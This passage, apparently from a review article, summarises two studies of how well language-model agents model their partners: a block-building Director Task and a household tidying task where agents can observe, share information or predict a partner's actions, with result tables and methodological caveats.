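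A long block that covers two squares looks long to a director facing its side and short to one facing its end, so two directors may describe it differently and both be right about their own view. To avoid confusing the builder, a director has to consider how the block looks from the other walls, which is a Level 2 visual judgement about size. The teams more often had trouble choosing the correct layer, though, and this caused most of their failed moves.

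The researchers tested 15 models as directors on 20 structures, always with GPT-4o-mini as the builder. After 20 turns, they scored the team's progress from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini also rated the directors' spatial reasoning and partner modelling. The partner-modelling score reflects whether a message added something new, used what only its sender could see, and acknowledged disagreements with the other directors.

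| Directors | Spatial reasoning | Partner modelling | Team progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven proprietary models | 0.829 | 0.642 | 0.387 |
| Eight open-weight models | 0.658 | 0.502 | 0.525 |

On average, the proprietary models wrote messages that scored higher, but their teams made less progress than those of the open-weight models. Individual models varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash, a proprietary model, had the highest score of the 15 at 0.675, while Mistral-7B, a much smaller open-weight model, scored 0.631 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.285.

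Nath and colleagues trace the difference to requests to remove blocks. A director who concentrates on what only its own wall shows tends to notice apparent mistakes and ask the builder to undo them. When three directors do this, the builder can spend its turns removing blocks. Across the 15 models, unnecessary removals accounted for 61% of the variation in progress. Adding how well directors used their own view raised this only to 63%, which suggests that skill at using one's own view harmed progress through the removals.

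This explanation is plausible, but the design may have favoured directors who said less. A program gave the builder a list of up to five moves that it had verified would bring the board closer to the target. Even with vague messages, the builder could choose a useful move from the list, whereas a director who insisted on a correction could lead the builder to choose a move outside it. A builder without this help might depend much more on accurate messages.

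The partner-modelling score is also only loosely related to perspective taking. A director can add new information and describe its own wall well without considering what the builder or the other directors need. The researchers found a stronger link with success when GPT-4o-mini judged whether all the messages in a turn, taken together, gave the builder enough information to identify a correct move. This combined score was usually lower when the builder missed the moves on the list, while individual directors' scores were nearly the same as on successful turns.

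### Observing a partner or predicting their next action

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, varied what agents know about a partner, which allows a more direct test of whether that knowledge helps. A robot and a simulated human tidy and prepare a home together, both controlled by the same language model. They know the layout of the rooms but have to find the objects, and they can't talk to each other. The researchers tested every combination of three additions on 1,000 tasks:

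- **Observing:** in the same room, each agent receives a description of what the other is doing, such as picking up an apple, and what the other currently sees.
- **Sharing:** in the same room, the agents combine everything they know about where objects are and what state they are in.
- **Predicting:** before choosing its own action, each agent has to say what the other will do next.

Without the additions, each agent keeps a record of the objects in the home and updates it only from its own field of view. Observing changes the calculation to

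new record = old record + what I see + what my partner sees

The simulator gives an agent its partner's view, so the agent doesn't need visual perspective taking. Sharing also gives each agent what the other saw earlier, as though they had told each other everything about the objects. Neither addition provides information about what the partner intends.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that the teams completed, first without prediction and then with it.

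| Information | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view only | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Sharing | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
| Observing | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Observing and sharing | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

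Observing and sharing had little effect on success but often made the work more efficient. Observing reduced the share of unnecessary actions for all four models, for example from 38% to 28% for DeepSeek. Sharing shortened tasks by about a quarter for Gemini and DeepSeek, probably because agents no longer had to search for objects their partner had already found.

Compared with having only its own view, Llama 8B, the smallest model, completed fewer tasks and took more steps with sharing alone, but did better when it could also observe its partner. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest this happened because, with sharing alone, objects appeared in new places in its record without any sign that the partner had moved them. If so, knowing where everything is doesn't fully replace knowing what a partner has done. The study ran each combination only once, so differences of a few points could be chance.

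Asking agents for predictions about their partner lowered success in 15 of the 16 comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance. The agents mentioned their partner much more often in their reasoning, but they may have left work undone because they expected the partner to do it. As in the Director Task, asking a model to say something about its partner changed what it did. Here, the prompt asking for predictions was also longer and listed the partner's available actions, so prediction itself may not explain the whole drop.

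Even with complete knowledge of the objects, the two Llama models wrongly predicted the type of the partner's next action more than half the time. The scoring was also generous, because an agent could get credit for naming the partner's current action. When only the next action counted, accuracy in predicting its type fell by about a third. The results are therefore good evidence against making these models predict what a partner will do, but we can't tell from them whether accurate predictions would help.
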